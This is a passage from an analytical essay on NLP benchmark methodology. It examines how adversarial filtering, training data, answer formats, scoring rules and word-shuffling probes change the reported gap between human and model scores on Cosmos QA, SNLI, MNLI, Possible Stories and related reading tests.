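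The formula $r = (s-g)/(1-g)$ gives a rough idea of how much of the rest came from cues. A RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 72.0% before filtering and 48.5% after. If the full model scores at these rates, $g$, on the items it does not solve by inference, then the share it does solve by inference, $r$, falls from 74% to 27%. A filter that removed only second-sentence cues would not have lowered $r$ like this. Some of the fall must come from removing cues that involve both sentences, such as shared words, which Le Bras and colleagues found more often in the removed items. RoBERTa also learned less from the filtered training set, and the rest of the fall comes from removing items that it had been solving by inference.

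In the published examples, the filter removed a pair in which the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and the second describes a man smiling. That item is easy, but it contains no trick. The filter kept a pair in which the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the second describes a man giving a speech. The answer key marks the second sentence as something that only might be true, which many careful readers would dispute. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuinely easy items, and suggest that future filters also consider whether the human score stays the same.

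They also argue that models trained on filtered data do better on unfamiliar tests. One such test, HANS, pairs sentences so that the second reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The judge near the lawyer slept" doesn't imply "The lawyer slept." On items of roughly this type, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 46.3% after training on a filtered third of it. Training on a random third gave only 19.6%, so the gain came from the choice of items.

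The gain is large, but it did not extend to every kind of item. On a set of items that need world knowledge or common sense, a random third of the data worked at least as well as the filtered third. The scores were 51.8% with all the data, 53.9% with the filtered third and 56.4% with the random third.

These results concern training data, and filtering can be good for training without producing a fair test. Still, a model that gets tricks like the judge and the lawyer wrong nearly three times out of four does not understand sentences better than people do, so the table's unfiltered gap of −4.5 must be too small. Filtering widens the gap, as it should, but the result can be 3, 9 or 15 points depending on the filter, and nothing in the procedure shows which is closest to the truth.

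### Eighteen models as filters

Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training data and the test, but Phang and colleagues filtered only the test, which shows more directly how filtering affects scores. They filtered Cosmos QA, Social IQa, SNLI and MNLI (a relative of SNLI with more varied texts) with each of 18 models in turn. The models ranged from a tiny one that scored 41.6% on the unfiltered Cosmos QA to one that scored 87.6%. The researchers fine-tuned all 18 on the unfiltered training data and tested them on every filtered version.

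For Cosmos QA, they used the WinoGrande settings, with 64 classifiers per round and a threshold of 0.75, on representations from models fine-tuned on 5,000 items. They repeated the fine-tuning and the filtering three times each and averaged the results. On most of the four tests, most filters removed over half of the items in the first round. A simple classifier could get the removed items right from the representations of a partly trained model.

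Stronger filters generally produced lower scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing gives about 33%. Cosmos QA scores fell less. Phang and colleagues suspect that this is because the models had not yet mastered Cosmos QA, so the filter identified fewer of its items as easy. That fits the idea that AFLite removes the items a model can already answer. On the other three tests, the very weakest models scored slightly higher as the filter got stronger, perhaps because a strong filter removes items that had misled them.

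The choice of filter also changed the ranking of the models. Nearly every model dropped several places when the test makers had used it as the filter, and none rose. On Cosmos QA, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the exact order depended on the filter. On SNLI and MNLI, the order was badly scrambled. Some of this is noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can swap two models. The drop for the model used as the filter is harder to explain as noise, since it happened almost every time.

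SNLI and MNLI include five annotators' individual labels for each item, so Phang and colleagues could also check how well people agreed on the remaining items.

| Model used as filter | Agreement on remaining MNLI items | Agreement on remaining SNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| The weakest of the 18 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-large | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| The strongest of the 18 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

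Agreement cannot fall below 60%, because the datasets only include items on which at least three of the five annotators gave the same label. The strongest filter therefore lowered agreement on MNLI more than halfway from its normal level to this minimum. Agreement on the items removed in the first round was about 90% regardless of the filter.

These rates can also serve as a human score for single annotators. Le Bras and colleagues give the same 88.1% as human performance on unfiltered SNLI. On unfiltered MNLI, the strongest model scored 90.8%, about 2 points above the annotators. After filtering with that model, the annotators scored 73.2% and every model scored 45% or below, a gap of at least 28 points. People disagree about many of the items behind this gap. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They think such items can still be useful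 if models are scored on how well they predict the split in people's answers, instead of against a single right answer.

Cosmos QA has no individual labels of this kind, so the human score on its filtered versions is unknown. That score would probably fall below 94% too, because the models' errors on αNLI, another commonsense test, were concentrated on disputed items.

### Writing questions against a live model

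Filtering can only select from existing items. Some test makers instead let people write questions while a model answers them. The writer sees at once whether the model got the question right, and has an incentive to keep trying until it gets one wrong.

Phang and colleagues looked at two tests made like this. Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, consists of sentence pairs that people wrote in three rounds. They wrote the first round to fool BERT-large and the other two to fool RoBERTa-large. AdversarialQA, which Bartolo and colleagues introduced in 2020, has SQuAD-style questions that people wrote to fool three models. Both tests were harder than ordinary ones for every model Phang and colleagues tried. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored at chance, and RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it.

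Random guessing would get about a third of the questions right, and RoBERTa-large did worse. A score below chance is a sign of selection. This test was made of questions that RoBERTa-large had gotten wrong, so the score can't measure how well it understands sentences. In a later version of the study, Phang and colleagues added a third method, which makes small changes to existing items, and again found that the ranking depended on the model used to make the test.

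Bowman and Dahl's objection to filtering, that it can stop a test from measuring skills the model already has, applies even more strongly here. A filter at least leaves a pile of rejected items that anyone can inspect, and Sakaguchi and colleagues published about 31,000 of theirs. A writer working against a live model soon learns which kinds of question it can handle and stops writing them, so those skills may never get into the test at all. (Bowman is also one of the authors of the study with 18 models, so the objection and much of the evidence for it come from the same group.)

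As with filtering, supporters hope that the resulting questions make better training material. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning workers to write questions either against a live model or without one, so that any difference between the two sets came from the model's presence and not from who the writers were. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources.

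Le Bras and colleagues found the clearest gains from training on HANS and ANLI, which researchers had built to defeat models of this kind. On more ordinary datasets, scores changed only slightly, with some rising and others falling. Both studies are consistent with the view that training on hard examples mainly helps models with other hard examples.

A test built against one model also goes out of date. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues propose a measure called AdvScore to check for this. It compares the abilities of people and models on the same items, and also identifies badly made items. A test counts as adversarial only while people do well on it and models do not. By that standard, SWAG stopped being adversarial about two months after its release, when BERT nearly matched the human score.

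### BERT's part in building Cosmos QA

Cosmos QA kept every question that passed the human checks, whether or not BERT could answer it. If it had selected questions that BERT gets wrong, its 25.6-point gap would be suspect, because the paper's best model is built on BERT.

Huang and colleagues did use BERT for a smaller task, choosing which distractor to replace with "None of the above" in 70% of those items. They fine-tuned three BERT models to rate how well an answer follows from the passage, from the question, and from both together. They then added up the three ratings for each distractor and replaced the one with the lowest total.

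This resembles the SWAG procedure, but it should have had much less effect on BERT's score. SWAG replaces an easy distractor with a harder one, whereas Cosmos QA replaces it with a stock phrase that is usually wrong. Huang and colleagues removed the distractor that BERT was least likely to choose and kept the other two, so the replacement changed few of BERT's answers.

The step does matter when compared with replacing a distractor at random, which would sometimes have removed the one that misled the model. If each distractor had a one-in-three chance of being replaced in 70% of the items, a model that misses 31.6% of the items would gain at most about 7 points. The real gain would be smaller, because the model might choose another wrong answer instead.

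If the step had especially disadvantaged BERT, BERT should do worse on Cosmos QA than its results elsewhere suggest. The unfiltered scores from Phang and colleagues show a faint hint of this. BERT-large beat BART-base, a smaller model of a different family, on both SNLI and MNLI, but lost to it on Cosmos QA by 61.9% to 63.4%. A difference of 1.5 points on 3,000 items could easily be chance, and even if it is real, it is much smaller than the gap of more than 25 points between human and machine scores.

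## Training data, answer format and scoring

The gap can also change by tens of points when the test items stay the same. BERT scored 67.1% on Cosmos QA after training on the test's own training set, but only 42.5% after training on RACE alone and 28.5% after training on SWAG alone. The gap was therefore 27, 52 or 66 points, depending on the training set. BERT gained 24.6 points when its training data changed from RACE to the test's own training set, almost as much as the 25.6 points that Huang and colleagues took as room for better reasoning.

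### Training on the test's own questions

Later models gained nearly as much from training on Cosmos QA. Ashida and Sugawara tested RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large on Cosmos QA after training them only on RACE. They also report DeBERTa's score after training on Cosmos QA. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) lists RoBERTa's score after the same training.

| Model | Score after RACE | Gap | Score after Cosmos QA | Gap |
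|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 42.5 | 51.5 | 67.1 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.2 | 29.8 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 66.8 | 27.2 | 87.8 | 6.2 |

Without Cosmos QA's training questions, DeBERTa did about as well as the much weaker BERT did with them.

These 25,588 questions could teach a model the format of the test, the habits of its writers, or facts about everyday life. Learning the format explains little of the change in score between training on RACE alone and training on Cosmos QA, because RACE items also have a passage, a question and four options. The main exception is the option "None of the above", which a model trained only on RACE's exam questions has not learned to avoid.

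If the questions mainly taught facts, other sources of everyday facts should help too. Lourie and colleagues tested this with T5-large, a Google model that writes out its answers as text. It scored 81.9% on Cosmos QA's development items after training on Cosmos QA alone, and 81.8% when trained at the same time on either ConceptNet or ATOMIC, a similar collection of everyday causes and effects. Training first on five other commonsense tests raised the score to 83.2%, a gain that could be partly luck on 3,000 items. They point out that the facts in these collections are not in question form, which may have kept the model from using them.

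Some of what a model learns from one test's training data carries over to other tests. On CommonsenseQA, T5-large needed about 10,000 of the test's own questions to reach a certain score, but only about 5,000 when it also trained on six other commonsense tests. Adding GLUE, a collection of general language tasks, did not reduce the number of questions needed.

The writers' habits probably account for much of the rest, which would fit ELECTRA's nearly equal gains with and without the passages. Huang and colleagues also trained BERT on increasingly large portions of the training set and found no significant improvement after 15,000 questions. Additional blog posts describe new situations, so a model that was learning facts might have kept improving for longer. This is weak evidence, because learning curves tend to flatten regardless of what the model is learning.

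### Possible Stories

The effect of training is easier to see on a test with few cues in its options. Ashida and Sugawara built Possible Stories from five-sentence stories. They used the first four sentences of each story as the passage and asked three or four crowdworkers to write two new endings each, as creatively as they liked. They then added three of the new endings to the original one, choosing a set varied enough that a question could have a single right answer.

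In one story, Cindy plants vegetable seedlings, knows that there are hungry groundhogs about, and puts up a short fence. These are the four endings:

- The groundhogs climb over the fence and eat the seedlings.
- The fence keeps out all the ground animals, but something still eats the vegetables.
- Cindy adds spikes to the fence, and they work.
- No groundhogs get over the fence, and Cindy has a good harvest in the fall.

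Two other workers then wrote two questions each, and each worker's two questions had to have different answers. One question about Cindy is which ending would be most likely if there were other hungry animals (answer: the second), and another is which would be the most positive outcome for her crops (answer: the fourth). Checkers rejected 13.8% of the questions. The finished test has 4,533 questions on 1,313 stories.

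This design removes the usual difference between right and wrong answers, because no one wrote any of the endings to be wrong.

The last column of the table gives the share of stories on which a reader got every question right.

| Reader | All parts | No passage | Every question on a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large after RACE | 60.2 | 58.1 | 19.9 |
| DeBERTa-large after RACE and Possible Stories | 92.1 | 87.0 | 74.7 |
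| People, vote of three | 92.5 | – | 76.5 |

After training on RACE alone, DeBERTa scored 32.3 points below people. Training on another 3,404 questions reduced the gap to 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error for a test of 671 questions.

Ashida and Sugawara emphasise the first gap because they wanted to test commonsense reasoning on a task the model had not seen before. They describe its score of 60.2% as far behind the human score. They would have had no gap to report if they had used scores from a model trained on the test's own questions, as Huang and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues reported a gap of 26 points for their best model, but without that training they would have reported a gap of 52 points for BERT.

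The choice of training data also changes which test looks harder. When DeBERTa is trained only on RACE, its gap with humans is 32 points on Possible Stories and 27 on Cosmos QA. When it is trained only on each test's own questions, the gaps are 4 and 6 points.

### What the 32 points measured

DeBERTa probably learned little common sense from the extra training. The training questions, with their stories and endings, come to about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel, which is too little text to teach how gardens, friendships, shops and weather generally work. The model must have learned most of what it needed during pretraining, so missing knowledge cannot account for most of the 32 points.

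The task may instead have been new to the model. Three of the options in an exam question usually conflict with the text, whereas all four endings in Possible Stories are compatible with the story, and the reader has to compare them under a condition that appears only in the question. The crowdworkers' instructions explained this, but DeBERTa was fine-tuned only on RACE exam questions.

An experiment with more conventional questions supports this explanation. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write ordinary reading questions and tested a DeBERTa-large model that had already trained on RACE. They then trained it further on at most 4,000 of the new questions and tested it on a group it had not trained on. Its score rose by only about 4 points on average, although it had started at just 64% to 74%. A similar amount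 of training raised scores on Possible Stories by 32 points. The obvious difference is that the model had already learned from RACE how ordinary reading questions work.

DeBERTa could also have learned the question writers' habits during training. Only 66 people wrote the questions in Possible Stories. Ashida and Sugawara made sure that no story appeared in both the training and the test set, but they do not report doing the same for writers. The endings contain few cues on their own, but a writer who has just picked an ending may describe it in the question. A simple program that picks the ending closest in meaning to the question got 47.1% right without the story or any training on multiple-choice questions. DeBERTa could have learned to do this matching better. Training raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 87.0% when it was never given the story, which is about nine tenths of its gain with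 the story.

But a crude cue would have helped weaker models too. BERT-large trained on the same 3,404 questions and scored 62.6%, while RoBERTa-large scored 81.7% and DeBERTa-large 88.5%, all without training on RACE. A model needed good pretraining to make use of the training questions. This fits the idea that the questions showed DeBERTa how to apply knowledge it already had, although a better model may also learn subtle cues faster.

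Models trained on Cosmos QA did worse on Possible Stories than models trained on RACE, a set of school exam questions. DeBERTa scored 51.3% after training on Cosmos QA, 9 points less than after RACE, and RoBERTa scored 38.3% against 50.5%. If training on Cosmos QA improved commonsense reading in general, it should have prepared the models better than school exams did. But RACE has about four times as many questions, so its size may be part of the reason.

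Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suggest a way to interpret results like this. They take a model that does well on an ordinary test and badly on a specially built one, train it on a few of the special items, and score it again on both tests. If it does well on both, its original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself probably has a weakness. If its score on the ordinary test falls, the two sets of items differ systematically, and the model may have adapted to quirks of the special items.

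All three happened in their experiments. Some of their sentence pairs, which were like those in SNLI, had irrelevant words such as "and true is true" added. These words lowered the accuracy of a model from before BERT, but training it on 100 examples restored over 90% of the loss. Training barely helped with misspelt words. On items about numbers, 100 examples restored all the lost accuracy, but the score on ordinary items dropped. The model had learned little arithmetic, and the number items were so uniform that three simple rules could get more than 80% of them right.

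By this scheme, Possible Stories looks like a case where the training data lacked variety. But Liu and colleagues require a check that the model has kept its old ability, and Ashida and Sugawara do not report how DeBERTa did on RACE afterwards. They also used 3,404 questions, many more than 100, which gave the model more chance to learn the writers' habits. The evidence still seems good enough to conclude that most of the 32 points came from the model's unfamiliarity with the task rather than an inability to reason about everyday events.

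The same argument does not fully apply to the 2019 gap on Cosmos QA. BERT had trained on 25,588 questions, so unfamiliarity with the task can hardly explain the gap that remained.

### Scoring whole stories

Ashida and Sugawara also counted how often a reader got every question about a story right. By this measure, the gap before training is 57 points instead of 32.

The larger figure follows almost entirely from the ordinary scores, so it adds little evidence of shallow understanding beyond them. If a reader gets each question right with probability $a$, independently of the others, the chance of getting all $n$ questions on a story right is $a^n$. In Possible Stories, 59% of the stories have four questions, 29% have three, 10% have two and 2% have one. For $a = 0.602$, the average over these stories is 19%, and DeBERTa scored 19.9%. For the trained DeBERTa the formula gives 75% (it scored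 74.7%), and for people 77% (they scored 76.5%).

DeBERTa's mistakes were scattered across the stories, as people's were. If it had understood some stories completely and others not at all, its mistakes would have clustered, and it could have got every question right on as many as 60% of the stories. Scoring by whole stories therefore widened the gap by 24 points while adding almost no information.

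### Correcting for guessing

The standard correction for guessing is the earlier formula for $r$, $(s-g)/(1-g)$, where $g$ is the chance score. It widens the Cosmos QA gap from 25.6 points to 34.

Correcting for chance divides the gap between human and machine scores by one minus the chance score. This multiplies the gap by 4/3 on a test with four options and doubles it on a test with two.

The number of answer options matters when comparing tests. Lourie and colleagues list scores for two tests with two options per question, αNLI and PIQA. PIQA is about practical problems. One PIQA question is how to find something lost on a carpet, and the reader chooses between covering the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net and covering it with a solid seal.

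| Test | Options | BERT-large | Human score | Gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 4 | 67.1 | 94.0 | 26.9 | 36 |
| αNLI | 2 | 66.8 | 92.9 | 26.1 | 52 |
| PIQA | 2 | 66.7 | 94.9 | 28.2 | 56 |

BERT's scores on αNLI, PIQA and Cosmos QA are within half a point of each other, and its gaps with human scores are nearly equal. After correction for guessing, BERT is much further behind people on the two-option tests, αNLI and PIQA. It gets only a third of the way from chance to a perfect score on those two, compared with 56% of the way on Cosmos QA.

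The correction assumes that a reader who does not know the answer is equally likely to pick any option, which is rarely true. Adding two absurd wrong options to a two-option question lowers the official chance score from 50% to 25% without making the question harder. Cosmos QA has a mild version of this problem. A guesser who never picks "None of the above" scores 28%, and using that as the chance score raises the corrected gap from 34 points to 36.

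### Answers without options

Huang and colleagues also tried the test without answer options. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues a text, on the passages, questions and right answers in the Cosmos QA training set. The model then wrote its own answers to test questions. For each of 200 questions, three crowdworkers marked which of four machine-written answers were plausible. An answer counted as correct only if all three had marked it.

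By this rule, 29% of the fine-tuned model's answers were correct, compared with 11% before fine-tuning. One passage is about a footballer with a partly torn groin muscle, and the question is what might happen if the injury does not heal in time. The fine-tuned model wrote that he may miss the next few games. The judges seem to have been generous at times, since the paper also marks as correct an answer in which a woman with a headache "would have gotten up early and spend the night in bed".

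It is tempting to set the 29% against the human score of 94%, which would make the gap 65 points. But the 94% comes from people choosing among four options. Huang and colleagues give no score for human-written answers under the three-judge rule, either in the main text or in the appendix on this trial. (Their results table has a row labelled "Human", but it contains the human judges' ratings of the machine's answers.)

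People would surely score below 94% under this rule. If each judge independently accepted a good human answer 90% of the time, all three would accept it only 73% of the time, and the gap would be 44 points. The model's score also depends on the rule. If two votes out of three had been enough, the model would still have scored 29% if the judges never disagreed, and about 73% if they decided independently and every answer had the same chance of acceptance. The real figure is probably between these two, but Huang and colleagues do not give the individual votes.

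Scoring by computer would avoid the cost of judges but raises other problems. With fine-tuning, BLEU, which counts sequences of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 10.7 to 21.0, while BERTScore, which uses BERT to compare meanings, rose only from 41.9 to 44.5. More than 84% of the answers that the judges accepted agreed in meaning with the official answer, but a comparison with the official answer would have rejected the rest.

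### Instructions and the human score

Test makers can also raise or lower the human score without changing the items. *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) introduced QuAIL, a test in which every question has the option "not enough information". That option is correct for one of the nine question types. The others concern facts in the text or require a guess based on world knowledge.

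Two volunteers answered 180 of these questions. Rogers and colleagues measured how well the volunteers and the answer key agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all nine types mixed, agreement was 0.60. The volunteers did not know when to guess and when to mark a question unanswerable. When the researchers presented the world-knowledge questions separately, agreement was 0.70 on those and 0.78 on the rest. On the unanswerable questions, it rose from 0.25 to 0.83.

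If we treat these numbers as accuracies corrected for chance, which is only roughly right, people got about 44% of the unanswerable questions right in the mixed set and 87% in the separated one. BERT scored 54.2% on these questions, so people were 10 points behind it or 33 points ahead, depending on how Rogers and colleagues presented the questions. The sample contains only about 20 questions of this type, so the figures are imprecise, but the change is too large to be sampling error.

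On Cosmos QA, the option "None of the above" may cause some confusion of this kind, because nobody can say exactly how implausible the other three options have to be for it to be correct.

### Passages and writers

Test makers also choose where to get the passages before anyone writes a question. Sugawara and colleagues expected difficult texts to produce difficult questions. They collected 620 questions on each of seven kinds of text, from children's stories to passages in graduate entrance exams. They then compared people's scores with the average score of eight models trained on RACE but not on the new questions.

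Difficult texts did not produce larger gaps. The correlation between passage length and the gap was 0.01. For reading level, measured by sentence and word length, it was −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation. Harder texts went with slightly smaller gaps, perhaps because people make more mistakes on them. Questions that involved numbers, logic, or the order and place of events were harder for models than others.

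Sugawara and colleagues conclude that the source of a passage does not significantly affect difficulty. Their data support the view that how hard a text is to read has little effect, but are less clear about the effect of its source. On questions with high agreement among people, the average gap between human and machine scores was 21.1 points for the children's stories and 11.0 for magazine articles. With around 400 such questions per source, a difference of 10 points is probably not due to chance. Cosmos QA also uses short, simple narratives, so its choice of blogs may have added a few points to its gap.

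How test makers train and select question writers also matters. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four groups. One group only wrote questions. Another also had to explain what made each question challenging. The other two completed a tutorial and three practice rounds, with feedback and selection after each round. Experts judged the work of one of these two groups, and mostly other crowdworkers judged the work of the other. About a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round. Each group produced roughly 1,500 questions.

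| Way of working | Human score | RoBERTa-large after RACE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 99.1 | 92.1 | 7.0 |
| Writing with explanations | 98.7 | 93.2 | 5.5 |
| Feedback from crowdworkers | 98.6 | 88.9 | 9.7 |
| Feedback from experts | 99.3 | 85.4 | 13.9 |

These scores are for questions on which all the checkers agreed, so ambiguity does not explain the differences. Expert feedback doubled the gap without adding obvious cues. Given the passage and the options but not the question, RoBERTa scored 52.0% on the expert group's questions and 69.9% on those from the group that only wrote questions. Asking for explanations did not help, perhaps because nearly half of a sample of 100 explanations were copies or near-copies of others.

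Huang and colleagues also took the Cosmos QA test questions only from their best writers. The right answers in the test set average 9.7 words, compared with 8.0 in the training set. Nangia and colleagues found that the groups with longer answers also had harder questions. Using only the best writers probably made the test questions somewhat harder for BERT than the training questions, but Huang and colleagues do not explain how they judged the writers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

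Nangia and colleagues also compared their questions with Cosmos QA and QuAIL. They gave the questions to 90 models trained on RACE and used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is from which test-takers get it right. Cosmos QA and QuAIL were both harder for these models than all four new sets, including the one with expert feedback. The researchers suggest this is because the makers of both tests steered writers towards certain kinds of question, such as those about causes, and they note that the passages differ too. But both tests also have a stock answer option that is usually wrong, which the models could not have learned from RACE. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore come from the same unfamiliarity that made Possible Stories look so hard.

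## Changing the items to test for reasoning

Training data, scoring rules and the choice of items all change the size of the gap, but none of them shows how a model arrives at its answers. For Cosmos QA, the closest thing to an explanation is an error analysis by Huang and colleagues. They attributed a third of 100 errors to choices that went against common sense, and most of the others to complicated passages, multi-step inferences or the option "None of the above".

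One of the model's errors on questions that take several steps of reasoning concerns a blogger with a headache. She had so much fun chatting with friends on Saturday night that she didn't go to bed until about seven in the morning. The question is what might have happened if she hadn't chatted with them. A reader has to work out that the late night caused the headache and then imagine the night without the chat. The right answer is that she would not have got up with a headache, but the model chose the option in which she is lonely and stays up all night.

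A model that cannot reason about everyday events would make mistakes like this, but a model that fails for some other reason might make them too. The labels are not enough to determine which kind of model made them.

### Labels and causes

The labels overlap. In one item from the complicated-reading group, a patient who has survived a suicide attempt walks out of her hospital ward unnoticed, and the question is what would have happened if the staff had done their job. The right answer is that they would have stopped her, but the model chose an option in which they help her reach the lift sooner. That answer also goes against common sense, so the error could just as well belong to the largest group.

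The analysis also lacks a comparison with the items that the model got right. Huang and colleagues estimate that 93.8% of the questions need common sense, so nearly all the errors would involve common sense even if the model failed at random. The comparison is possible only for the "None of the above" items, because only their share of all the items is known. The model did worse on those items than on the rest, though chance alone would produce an excess of errors that large about one time in twenty.

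In the daycare item, the model chose the option in which the mother leaves her baby alone at home. Huang and colleagues grant that this option and the intended one, finding a babysitter, could both be correct, but they rule out the first because leaving a baby alone isn't safe. A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked this information, failed to apply it, or selected an answer the passage allows rather than what a sensible mother would do.

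A second version of the item would help to separate them. If the passage were about a dog and a dog daycare centre, leaving the animal at home for a few hours would be a reasonable choice. A model that picks "alone at home" for the dog but not for the baby is taking account of the difference between them, while a model that picks it for both probably isn't.

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) left the items unchanged but divided the questions in 12 reading tests into easy and hard ones. A question counted as hard if their model got it wrong when given only its first two words and the answer was not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. On MCScript, the test about everyday activities, an attention network from before BERT scored 75.5% overall and 28.7% on the hard questions.

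The model's 28.7% on the "hard" questions is well below the 50% expected from guessing, mostly because of how "hard" was defined. The model had already failed all of these questions with the shortened wording, so 28.7% is the share it got right when given the full question. Its score of 71.1% on the whole test is more worrying, because it saw only the first two words of each question.

The researchers then read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each test without knowing which were which. On MCScript, none of the easy questions required the reader to combine several sentences, but nine of the hard ones did. Questions that needed outside knowledge were more common in the hard group in 10 of the 12 tests. This comparison is better evidence than labels on errors alone, but the relationship between needing outside knowledge and difficulty is weak. In tests where a model copies its answer from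 the passage or writes its own, the need for knowledge explained about 8% of the variation in scores. Sugawara and colleagues found no such relationship in the multiple-choice tests, the format Cosmos QA uses.

### Adding words that mean nothing

Another approach is to change an item in a way that should make no difference to someone who understands it. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested a fine-tuned BERT-large this way in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*

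In one MCScript story, the narrator wakes at seven. The options for what time they wake up are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". Si and colleagues shuffled the words of the question and the wrong option together and added the result to the end of the passage: "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" They reshuffled any string whose word order was too close to the original or that still contained a wrong option intact. The added words therefore don't form a statement, and the right answer stays the same.

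A second experiment left the passage unchanged and replaced each wrong option with a sentence from the passage whose words had been shuffled, so the model had to choose between a normal answer and gibberish.

| Test | Chance score | Original items | Gibberish added to the passage | Gibberish as the wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCScript | 50 | 87.7 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| MCScript2.0 | 50 | 83.9 | 41.2 | 15.4 |
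| RACE, middle school | 25 | 75.6 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| RACE, high school | 25 | 64.7 | 34.5 | 43.3 |
| DREAM (dialogues) | 33 | 62.8 | 42.0 | 30.6 |

With the added words, BERT scored 36.2% on MCScript, below the 50% or so expected from guessing, so the words drew it to the wrong option rather than merely confusing it. It must have switched from right to wrong on at least 59% of the items it had originally answered correctly. A model that favours the option with more matches in the passage would make these errors, because the added string contains the words of the wrong option but not those of the right one. In the second experiment, BERT chose the gibberish over a sensible answer on more than 85% of the MCScript items.

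Si and colleagues also tested BERT on one item while filling in the wrong option with a shuffled string, one word at a time. The passage is about ordering pizzas by phone. With the wrong option blank, BERT gave the right one a probability of 89%. Adding the word "number" lowered that probability from 79% to 46%, and after the last word, "call", it was 10%.

The wrong options in Cosmos QA reuse words from the passage, so a BERT model trained on it may have learned not to rely on such matches. Adding words from the wrong options to the passage could then lower its accuracy less, or even raise it. The result shows that BERT relied on word matching when matching helped it answer the training questions, as matching apparently did in MCScript.

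In another set of experiments, Si and colleagues altered the training items and left the test items intact. BERT scored 86.5% on MCScript after training on passages with their words in random order, only 1.2 points less than after normal training. They concluded that BERT doesn't need correct syntax to solve the task. BERT scored 76.8% after training without passages, and 72.5% after training without passages or questions.

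The 86.5% doesn't quite support that conclusion. BERT had learned a lot about word order during pretraining and was tested on normal passages, so it could still have used word order when it answered. The experiment shows only that fine-tuning on MCScript taught it hardly anything that depends on word order. MCScript is also an extreme case. On the middle-school part of RACE, training on shuffled passages lowered the score from 75.6% to 63.2%.

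### Removing word order

Testing whether a model uses word order requires shuffling the test passages as well. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, use a theory from psychology to explain why word order should matter. According to this theory, a reader decodes the words and grammar, connects neighbouring statements, and builds a "situation model", a coherent picture of who did what, where, when and why.

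In one example, a princess climbs out of a high tower while her mother is asleep and wanders off into a forest. Readers are asked what would have happened if the mother had been awake, and a reader who pictures the situation correctly answers that the princess would soon have been caught. If the words of the passage are shuffled, a reader can no longer tell who climbed and who slept. An item that a model can still answer after shuffling is therefore a poor test of whether the model builds a situation model.

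*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* reports such tests for ten datasets. The researchers listed 12 skills that reading might require, and for each one they removed the information that the skill uses. For example, they dropped words like "not" and "every" to remove explicit logic, and shuffled the sentences to remove the order of the argument. If a fine-tuned BERT still got an item right, they concluded that the item does not require the skill. They drew no conclusion from a wrong answer, because a different model might have answered correctly without the missing information.

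These are some of the results for RACE, the English exams, where guessing gives 25%.

| What the researchers did to the passage | BERT-large |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8 |
| Removed causal words such as "because" | 68.2 |
| Removed logical words | 67.7 |
| Shuffled the order of the sentences | 66.8 |
| Kept only content words | 62.0 |
| Shuffled the words within each sentence | 59.7 |
| Shuffled all the words | 51.7 |

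With all the words in random order, BERT kept 61% of its above-chance accuracy. When it was also trained on shuffled passages, it scored 54.7% and kept 68%. The table shows that most of the questions BERT could answer were a weak test of grammar or of how events fit together. It doesn't measure how well BERT reads shuffled text, because BERT can get part of this accuracy without the passage.

The small loss from removing "because" is harder to interpret. In a commonsense reading test, the reader has to supply causes that the text leaves out. A model that scores almost as well without the word "because" may be ignoring causes, or it may be inferring them.

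One of the RACE passages is about Chris Ulmer, a teacher who begins each class by calling up his students individually to give them admiration and a high-five. The question is what we can learn about him, and the right answer is that he praises his students one by one. The other options are that he is another child's favourite teacher, that he uses videos to teach, and that he asks his students to help each other. BERT still picked the right answer after the researchers shuffled all the words in the passage, although they thought the item looked unsolvable for people. But the words "admiration", "individually" and "student" are still in the shuffled text, and a person who spotted them could make a good guess.

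The researchers also took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly with the normal passage and judged by hand whether a person could find a reason for the right answer in the shuffled one. They judged that a person could for 30% of the questions, while BERT answered 75% correctly with the shuffled passages. This comparison is unfair to people because BERT gets credit for lucky guesses. Someone who solved 30% and guessed the rest would score about 48%. The remaining 27-point difference probably comes from cues that people don't notice, but 20 questions are too few to measure it well.

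### Changing the facts

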